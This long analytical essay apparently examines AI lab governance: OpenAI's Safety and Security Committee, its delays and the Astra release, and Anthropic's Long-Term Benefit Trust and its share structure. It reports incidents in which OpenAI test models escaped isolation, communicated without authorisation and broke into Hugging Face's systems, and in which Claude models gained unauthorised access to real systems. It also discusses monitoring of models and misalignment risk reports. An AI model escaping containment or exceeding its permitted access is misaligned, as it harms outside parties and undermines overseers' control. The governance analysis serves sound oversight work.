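OpenAI explains in *Our structure* that it put nearly all of the foundation's directors on the company's board "to avoid fragmented governance". The overlap helps oversight because the foundation's directors hear whatever the company's board hears. But directors who sit on both boards also supervise decisions they helped to make.

| | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | Foundation only |
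|---|---|---|---|
| After the October 2025 restructuring | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| After 9 September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 |

David Vélez, the head of Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers. A September review of OpenAI's compliance by the coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) found that six of the ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

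D'Angelo, one of the six, is on the SSC. He runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer. His vote to dismiss Altman in 2023 suggests he is willing to oppose management, but he has a business reason to stay on good terms with it.

Paul Christiano is the second director to serve only on the foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment on 9 September 2026. He also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions, and he helped develop the now standard method of training models from human feedback. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

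He was appointed seven weeks before the deadline in paragraph 14. Delaware had asked for at least two directors who were not on the company's board, and OpenAI clearly met that condition. California's wording is less clear because it refers to a "current" director. That could mean someone who was already serving when the parties signed, and OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to the foundation's board alone. OpenAI instead recruited a newcomer, and no dual director gave up a seat. But "current" could just as easily mean someone who is a director at the deadline, and even *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile advocacy page, accepts that OpenAI met the requirement.

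The memorandum also requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission "at least annually". Not For Private Gain expected the first report around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, but none had appeared when it wrote its review. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. A short delay would be hard to call a breach, because the clause sets no date and OpenAI could reasonably argue that a report on its first year has to come after that year ends. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover when the SSC used its powers, what resources it had, and how it learned of safety incidents.

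If none of the earlier members has left, the SSC now has five members, three of whom are dual directors. If the committee decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need one more vote, from D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman, to stop a release. On the full foundation board they would need four more votes.

### Christiano's reasons and his government job

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano, the new member, is blunter than committee members usually are about the company they oversee. He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and describes these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if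 it "rises to the occasion".

Christiano also wrote that his joining the SSC neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC does poorly by this standard because its proceedings are confidential. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members and OpenAI's leaders took the issues, but outsiders cannot check that impression.

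Christiano adds research expertise to a committee on which Kolter was previously the only AI researcher. He has spent years working on the problem of AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. His past at OpenAI could make him more sympathetic to the company, though his statement contains no sign of this.

Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced AI models. According to a footnote in the foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The OpenAI recusal avoids a conflict of interest, since he might otherwise help the government test a model whose release he could vote to stop. The recusal extends to all model evaluations presumably because testing competitors' unreleased models would raise other problems.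 As a result, CAISI loses one of its most experienced evaluators for this work.

### Staff and expertise

The SSC's members are all part-time directors. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told the Associated Press in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the SSC, particularly if it could hire staff. Almost a year later, Calvin and four others signed Not For Private Gain's review, which found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help with oversight. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive.

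The committee may have help from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI said in 2024 that committee members would have regular contact with the company's safety and security teams, and some employees may spend much of their time preparing material for the committee. But those employees report to the managers whose decisions the committee reviews.

Paragraph 13 makes the apparent shortage harder to explain, because it gives the foundation's board the final decision on what support it reasonably needs. The company therefore cannot simply refuse to provide staff for the SSC. Either the board has not asked for them, or it has asked and nobody has made the request public. Nine of the eleven directors who would make the request also sit on the board of the company that would pay. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this clause, though the rating rests as much on missing information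 as on signs of a breach. The memorandum places the duty to provide resources on the company and sets no minimum for the SSC, so *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the case when it claims that the memorandum obliges the foundation to staff the committee properly.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics some support at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain reads this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not think of the foundation as an overseer. But the question was about research, and the foundation could oversee safety without doing research.

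The evidence is weaker on the company's Preparedness team, whose head was one of the five employees on the original SSC. *OpenAI Report Card* claims that OpenAI dissolved the team just before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to its summary, OpenAI has closed four safety groups since the restructuring, but in the longer text the same four closures span about two years. The source it links to is a careers website. A company can also close a team and move its work elsewhere. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that assesses threats and safeguards, was still part of OpenAI's plans at the end of July.

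The SSC's members mainly need to know whether people with the right expertise still report to them. Some of those people have left. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported the departure of one of the company's top safety and policy executives in July 2026. Outside assessors might give the committee a second source of evidence. OpenAI began to admit them in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

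### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he testified at the trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that on many other occasions the committee had also delayed the model by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

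This sworn testimony is the best evidence that the SSC affects what OpenAI does. Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed judging a supervisor by how many decisions change after somebody challenges them. On Kolter's account, at least two did, plus the less formal cases. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI compliant on this point and calls the testimony encouraging.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The testimony would fit a three-day delay to finish paperwork or a three-month delay over a dangerous capability. It also doesn't include the number of releases the committee approved without delay. Kolter was describing his own committee, in a case where OpenAI had an interest in showing that the nonprofit still had real control.

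The lack of resistance is hard to interpret for the same reason. Managers may respect the committee, or it may never have asked them for a major sacrifice. Kolter spoke in both 2025 and 2026 of requesting delays, although the memorandum allows the committee to require them. There is no public record of the committee trying to overrule management.

### Astra and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Astra model was a harder case. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, to decide whether a model is safe to release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman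 Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI had released the model by 4 September.

Although the gap was at most three days, the committee could have started its review weeks before, because OpenAI had warned as early as 7 August that Astra might reach this level. The larger problem was that the framework, as Not For Private Gain points out, contained no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model got that far. It had not done so when it gave Astra the designation. The company was therefore choosing safeguards for its most dangerous model while preparing to release it, when the pressure to launch was strongest.

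OpenAI responds that it saw the problem and slowed down. In August it promised to update the framework, applied its strictest security requirements to work on Astra, and paused the training and tests that did not yet meet them. Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI some credit but argues that a safety policy should change before a serious incident rather than in response to one.

The framework was out of date in other ways too. OpenAI had last revised it in April 2025, despite a commitment to review it at least once a year, and it did not mention the SSC's power to stop a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and the EU's code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, the new document omits the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches the Critical level in certain fields, and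 it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases externally. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million each time it violates this narrower document, but the earlier, stricter framework is voluntary.

Without clear written limits for a model like Astra, the SSC's judgement becomes the main check. The committee has the final say on releases, including Astra's, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. It is unclear whether the members asked for changes to Astra, set conditions or accepted management's plan unchanged. Christiano joined the committee only after the launch.

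### What the committee heard about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' hacking ability when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what the company's staff noticed and when. In late May, one internal team saw forbidden internet access and signs of unauthorised communication between agents. After an outage, the security team opened an incident on 5 July, made repairs and allowed the tests to resume within days. The leaders of that response did not know the significance of what the first team had seen. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, staff made the connection the next day, and the company made the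 matter public on 21 July.

The SSC first appears in the public record at that point. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on new infrastructure controls and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI then promised to discuss the finished review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. Its long account of 26 August does not mention the committee.

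None of this shows when the committee first heard of a problem. Not For Private Gain does not establish whether the committee's members played any part in the events or had heard about earlier failures to contain models. It seems unlikely that they knew about the warning signs in May, since even the people in charge of the July response did not grasp them. If the company's board did not know either, Kolter's right to see what the board sees would not have helped him.

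The days after 5 July matter more, but the published accounts do not show whether OpenAI told the committee about the security incident. If it did, members could have asked whether the tests should resume, and either did not ask or accepted the answer, which would point to a failure by the committee. If it did not, OpenAI treated a formal security response involving its most capable research models as something the committee did not need to know about, which would suggest that the committee's access to information was inadequate.

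OpenAI and its critics disagree about how foreseeable the incident was. OpenAI emphasises that the models exploited previously unknown flaws, and that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals, that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident, and that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on these tests. It calculates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

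Not For Private Gain argues that the incident was foreseeable and avoidable. It cites a finding that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". It also stresses that OpenAI recognised its own models' role only after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI's first announcement credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. Both statements can be true, because the team raised the alarm three days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

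State attorneys general were harsher in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which accuses the company of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and possible violations of state and federal law. The letter quotes press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several simultaneous evaluations. If those reports are accurate, better briefings for the SSC would have solved only part of the problem, because the people who prepared them also lacked complete information.

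Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by mid-September. OpenAI has been more open than its committee. It published a technical report and allowed two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the models' behaviour. Official inquiries may reveal more. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is investigating the incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from the company about its safety incidents.

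### Does a power over releases reach an internal model?

The model behind most of the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The SSC's best-known power is to halt a release, so the committee may not have been able to stop this model even with perfect information.

The California memorandum gives reasons to think that the committee's authority covers testing a model's hacking skills with safeguards switched off. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, and it has a right to approve the company's actions "relating to safety and security", which in the ordinary sense of the words include such a test. It can also require "mitigation measures", which would seem to include monitoring or postponing a test. After the incident, OpenAI briefed the committee on controls for internal research systems, which supports this reading.

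Other parts of the text point to a narrower power. The only measure the memorandum names is halting a release, and "up to and including" could make that the most the committee may demand. Stopping a major training run can cost more than postponing a product, so OpenAI could argue that the committee has no power to require it. The approval right also has to match earlier practice, which OpenAI described in 2024 in terms of model launches. The unpublished contract may settle the question. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the relevant wording and to explain what it counts as a safety and security decision.

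Even on the broad reading, the committee would need an occasion to use its power. A release provides one because it is a single event for which the company prepares test results. An internal model can go through hundreds of training runs and tests without anyone having to consult the SSC. Directors who meet from time to time could not approve each one, and OpenAI could not do research if it had to wait for their approval.

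The committee could approve the rules instead. It might require that all tests of hacking ability be monitored, and that tests restart after a breach of containment only with its consent. Under the second rule, the committee would have decided whether to resume in July, provided that staff had recognised the breach. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate concerns and who can stop a run or approve a restart, but its August account describes no role for the committee in them.

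### The training pauses

OpenAI has shown that it will stop expensive work for safety reasons. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. During the pause it strengthened security and moved staff to safety work. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays to its research. Not For Private Gain records that OpenAI restarted that run two days later.

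The pause does not show that the SSC can make the company stop. Going by OpenAI's account, management may have acted alone and briefed the committee afterwards, or the members may have insisted on a pause that management did not want. The account also leaves unclear whether management or the committee decided to restart. Unless management needs the committee's approval to restart, it can end a pause it chose whenever the commercial pressure becomes too great. OpenAI paused training again later in September, after Christiano had joined the committee.

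Some decisions will always have to be made before a committee of part-time directors can meet. Under OpenAI's new procedures, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Restarting the activity can wait for a meeting, so the directors have time to question it.

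## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Paul Christiano was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before he joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's committee can hold back a model, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do. But the trustees elect most of Anthropic's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, while the committee cannot change who runs OpenAI.

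OpenAI's old board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, but he was reinstated in less than a week. At Anthropic, trustees who neither work for the company nor own any of it can choose directors, who in turn can dismiss the chief executive. How effective this arrangement is depends on whether the trustees keep their seats on the board filled and on who can overrule them.

### A stockholder with no money at stake

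The idea for the trust dates from 2021, when Anthropic's first investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would later elect directors. The company spent the next two years reworking the legal structure and choosing members, and the trust took its present form in 2023.

Anthropic's announcement that year explained that, under company law, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. The public has none of these powers, although it may suffer the worst effects of a dangerous AI system. As a PBC, Anthropic may weigh the public's interests against profit, but the public still cannot hold its directors to account. Anthropic created the trust to address this, as a stockholder with a duty to consider the public's interests.

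In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. Delaware also permits a "purpose trust", which has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, designed by the company's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Its goal mirrors the company's. Trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances the pursuit of profit with its mission of developing AI responsibly and with the interests of the people its conduct affects. This duty is looser than the rule for OpenAI's committee, whose members must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they deal with safety.

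The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, this stock gives the trust general authority to elect and remove the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the authorised seats on the board. The stock carries no economic rights and no vote on other shareholder business. Anthropic consolidated the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one in September 2026.

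The trustees gained this authority in stages. At first they could elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money. They were to reach a majority within four years. Anthropic wanted time to correct an untested design, and it suspected that young companies work best when they have few people to satisfy. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

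### How trustees win and keep their seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors. Schuett and colleagues recommended the same method for ethics boards.

The company keeps some influence over appointments, since trustees must consult its directors and chief executive and consider their views. Terms last only a year, which according to Morley and colleagues ensures that trustees frequently re-evaluate one another. But short terms also give trustees little protection, because nobody needs a reason to drop one whose term has ended. Only the trustees vote, however, so a manager who wanted to remove one would first have to persuade the others. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the lawyers' account describes a way to dismiss a trustee mid-term.

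Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to sue the trustees. The trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. They can probably sue only if the trustees break the trust's rules, not because they dislike a decision. Morley and colleagues mention no similar right for anyone acting on the public's behalf. OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on this point because California's attorney general can enforce it.

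Trustees are barred from owning shares in Anthropic, but they could still gain from good relations with it, for example by taking a job there later. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his conduct as a trustee, but a compulsory gap between the two roles would reduce the risk of such influence.

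Trustees also help the company they oversee. When Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July 2026, Anthropic announced that he would contribute his insight to its economic research. This kind of work lets a trustee see the company more closely, but it also makes the trustee something of a colleague to the people they oversee.

### What trustees can find out

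Under their agreement with Anthropic, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or because the effort would clearly exceed the benefit. The trustees' right to information is broader than Zico Kolter's at OpenAI, which mostly depends on what the company's board receives. But the trustees, too, have to know what to ask for. Morley and colleagues do not explain who decides when the trustees and the company disagree about a request.

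Anthropic must notify the trustees in advance of a few large decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes how this worked in September 2026. Its author, who writes under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, studied the company's certificate of incorporation, its basic legal document. The certificate requires notice, for example, before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable model to somebody else or before a majority of its shares changes hands. Notice does not let the trustees veto a decision, but it gives them time to talk to the directors or replace them. Neither example would cover an ordinary product launch or an internal test.

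Morley and colleagues mention no separate budget or staff for the trust, only access to the company's resources. At least two trustees run other organisations full-time. Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They probably depend heavily on what Anthropic's employees prepare for them.

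### From a trustee's worry to a changed decision

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can give advice and can elect and remove directors, so they can affect a model only through other people.

Suppose a trustee fears that Anthropic is about to release an unsafe model. She first needs evidence, which she can request, and then has to persuade her fellow trustees. If they decide by simple majority and four of them are in office, she needs two of the other three. The trustees can then advise management to wait. If management refuses, they can turn to the board, which can order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. If the directors also refuse, the trustees can replace the ones they elected.

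The trustees can compel action only at this last step, and even then they cannot dictate the result. The new directors would owe their duties to the company, not the trust, and would have to examine the evidence and decide for themselves. By then the model might already be in use. Anthropic never intended the trust for quick interventions. In 2023 it expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and to make sure, for instance, that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully instead of always trying to be first to market.

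In early October 2026 the trustees could not have counted on a board majority, even if all the directors they had elected agreed with them. One of the trust's four seats was empty, so the board had three directors elected by the trust and three others. Under the certificate as loops describes it, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the board had split three to three over a release, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have decided the vote on his own management's plan. The trustees could have filled the empty seat to make a four-to-three majority possible.

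### Nine trustees and four directors

Nine people have served as trustees since 2023.

| Trustee | Known for | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures US, later the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 | January 2026 |
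| Jason Matheny | RAND, a research organisation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | California Supreme Court, Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | |

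The trust has apparently not had all five members since Matheny left in December 2023. After Christiano left, it had three for more than a year. It had three again in the first half of 2026 and for some weeks after Cuéllar left. One seat was still empty in late October. With three trustees, two can presumably outvote the third on every decision, including the choice of new trustees.

The trust has elected four directors.

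| Director | Known for | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | February 2026 | |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | |

Anthropic (2026) credits the trust with appointing Kreps and Hastings, and it also announced Narasimhan as the trust's choice. The trust's role in Liddell's appointment is less certain, because the announcement did not mention the trust and loops attributes his seat to it by process of elimination.

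The trust elected its first director later than the news site Vox had reported it would. Vox gave the date as autumn 2023, but Kreps did not join the board until May 2024. Directors chosen by the trust first held a majority, with four of the seven seats, when Narasimhan joined in April 2026. That was within the four years Anthropic had promised, though the funding milestones may have entitled the trustees to a majority earlier. Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and by 7 October the trustees had not replaced him. So although the trust has the right to elect a majority, its directors had formed one for only weeks.

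A careful search for a director can reasonably take months, and the trustees might work faster in an emergency. But they can threaten to replace directors only if they have candidates ready. OpenAI's old board had no committed successor when it dismissed Sam Altman, and the vacancy quickly became a crisis.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and opened 34% above their offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Anthropic used the listing to give its seven co-founders a controlling vote, although a listing usually exposes managers to investors who want quick profits.

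*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's five classes of stock. Members of the public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together can never carry more than 49.9% of the total vote. A single Class F share, held by a company the founders own, carries the other 50.1%. It has no economic value, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Class N shares are for business partners such as Amazon and Google. They have the same economic value as Class A shares, but their holders can vote only when the law requires it. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which let them vote only on limited matters.

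The fifth class is the trust's Class T share, which the trust uses to elect four directors. The founders' Class F share can decide the election of the other three. In 2023 Anthropic had created a seat for investors to give their views direct representation on the board "into the future". Under the new arrangement, investors cannot fill any seat against the founders' wishes.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. They could give away up to 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. This separates their power from their wealth, which in that respect makes them a little more like the trustees. It also means they would not lose control if they made the company less valuable.

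Anthropic set up the trust to make its board more independent, but the trust's power also gives the company a legal basis for putting an insider on its nominating committee. Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board, and this exempts it from having an independent committee to handle nominations and governance. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

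### Overruling the trust

The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on an amendment. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, so this route should now be closed. Finally, under what Anthropic called a "failsafe", a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow with the trust's power.

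In the September 2026 certificate, loops found no provision that lets other stockholders overrule the trust. The certificate allows Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only if the trust consents and several classes of stockholders approve by large majorities. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by 7 October. The company had also not published a voting agreement that appears to include the trust and might restrict whom the trust can elect. loops thought that the stock market listing might lead to the publication of both documents.

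*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the later filing by a writer who follows AI companies, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the most important question is now whether the founders can win their employees' support, rather than how many investors would have to unite against the trustees.

An example shows how far the founders could get alone. Suppose that the trustees have replaced two directors, the new board has postponed a major release, and the founders want to reverse this. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them can commit its 50.1%. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion in all. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 16.9 billion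 shares. At most 16.1 billion of these can be Class A, so the founders own at least 10.4% of that class. If all seven vote the same way, they have at least

50.1% + (0.104 × 49.9%) ≈ 55.3%

of the general vote. This is enough to win any ordinary resolution, but it cannot remove a single Class T director, because only the trust can do that. The founders would need the override.

If the override required a two-thirds supermajority of these general votes, the founders would need about a quarter of the votes that other people hold. If it required 85%, they would need about two-thirds of them. Both thresholds are hypothetical, and on Mowshowitz's reading the founders would have to persuade employees rather than the public. But the choice of voters matters as much as the percentage, because the founders start any general vote with more than half of the total and have no votes as holders of Class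 E stock.

If no majority of the founders agrees on a position, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If 60% of Class A votes went to one side, so would 60% of the Class F votes. Public shareholders, who normally cannot change the outcome of a vote, would then decide it.

Employees played a similar role at OpenAI in 2023, when most of the staff threatened to resign unless Altman returned. Anthropic employees who wanted to overrule the trustees could vote to do so without risking their jobs. They might want to protect the value of their shares, or they might side with the trustees, since many people join Anthropic because of its focus on safety. Either way, a trustee who plans a confrontation has to think about how to explain it to employees. OpenAI's directors neglected this, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats.

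### The safety policy and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary rulebook for deciding which safeguards its models need. Under this policy, the company writes risk reports, which argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. According to *The Filing*, a June 2026 blog post on thesythesis.ai, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees can request an outside review of a risk report, approve the reviewers and receive safety briefings.

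A blog is weak evidence for the terms of a company's safety policy, but if its description is right, the review is probably the trustees' most useful tool for judging a model. None of the four trustees in office could easily tell whether a technical argument about a model's behaviour is sound, but they could hire people who can, and a critical review would give them specific findings to take to the board. Their approval of the reviewers matters too, because a company choosing its own reviewers could choose lenient ones. The right would still not let the trustees stop a release during the review.

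METR, an outside evaluator, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, but it is unclear whether the trustees had any part in arranging the review.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later said that it was analysing the incidents in depth, had already changed some of its practices, and planned to work with METR on an independent review. It is not known when the trustees heard about the incidents, what they asked or whether they pressed for any of these steps. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI at least said publicly that it was briefing its safety committee.

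The trust was in a weak position to respond. On the day of the disclosure it had four trustees, one of whom had joined three weeks earlier. Cuéllar, who had helped lead California's working group on advanced AI models, had left in August for his job at the company. The trust's fourth seat on the board had been empty since May. The trustees may still have given sound advice in private, but they would not have had the votes to make the board do something that Dario Amodei opposed.

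In October, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell. If loops is right about Liddell, the trust chose both of them. The committee may be the trustees' most direct way to influence a decision about a model, since its members are directors and can raise a problem at the next board meeting. Narasimhan has spent his career in an industry where products need extensive safety trials, but neither man is an AI researcher.

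### Is the trust powerless?

In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked the safety practices of AI companies, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could act against stockholders' wishes. Stockholders could overrule the trust, and nobody outside the company knew how large a majority they needed. A few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might reach the threshold easily. Even if stockholders never overruled the trust, the possibility could make trustees timid, because a serious confrontation might lose them their powers. AI Lab Watch suspected that Anthropic was keeping the terms secret because they were weak.

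That last step goes too far, since companies keep agreements with their investors private for many reasons. The point about timid trustees is harder to answer. It also means that an absence of clashes with management proves little, because the trustees may be satisfied with its decisions or may have concluded that they would lose.

Anthropic had defended the override in 2023. It called the trust an experiment, admitted that such designs rarely work the first time, and wanted a way to repair it without needing the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues add that the override protects stockholders against the trustees. Their argument is reasonable, although as the company's lawyers they had an interest in defending their design. Without any override, five people who choose their own successors would control most of the board of one of the world's most valuable companies, and nobody could correct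 them if they used that power badly. AI Lab Watch accepted that some other group should perhaps have power over the trust, and objected mainly to the secrecy.

The stock market listing has resolved part of the criticism. Amazon and Google now hold stock that mostly cannot vote, so they cannot lead a revolt against the trust. A listed US company must also report the election or departure of a director within four business days, which makes it easier to see how the trustees use their main power. But AI Lab Watch's worry about investors now applies to the founders. The trust therefore protects well against shareholders who want Anthropic to cut corners on safety, but much less well against founders who have persuaded themselves and their staff that a risk is worth taking.

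Readers discussing AI Lab Watch's post distinguished between bodies that are ineffective by design and those that are ineffective in practice. The trust is not powerless by design. Its trustees have elected four directors and can remove directors without asking management, while OpenAI's safety committee has no comparable removal power. The trust's record in practice is weaker, with a late first election, long vacancies and a majority that lasted only weeks. No public evidence shows that the trustees have ever removed a director or changed a decision about a model. By contrast, Kolter has testified under oath that OpenAI's committee made two formal requests for delay.

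Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership supports this view. The S-1 lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four in office in October had built a career in it. Christiano, a trustee until April 2024, had. Knowledge of institutions helps trustees choose capable directors, which is most of their job, but is less help in deciding which test results to request.

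The trust will matter more as the founders leave. The Class F share lapses once the number of founders in their joint company has been below three for 90 days. Nobody would then have a guaranteed majority of the general vote, but the trust's share has no expiry date and would still elect most of the board. Under the plan that KSL describes, the board would then divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, a system companies have often used to fend off hostile takeovers. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors of such a board only for cause. The trust's general authority to remove the directors it elects suggests that Anthropic has made an exception for them. Without that exception, the trust would become the company's most powerful stockholder but lose the ability to dismiss a director over a disagreement about safety.

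## Outside evaluators and employees as sources of evidence

The trustees at Anthropic and the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) work part-time and seldom test models themselves. They have to judge models by what other people tell them, and most of those people report to the managers under review. Outside evaluators and employees willing to bypass their managers might tell them things that management would have left out.

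### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic makes this kind of argument in its risk reports. One section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, the danger that models act on goals their developers did not intend. The section relies on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret, and that safeguards would probably keep most kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

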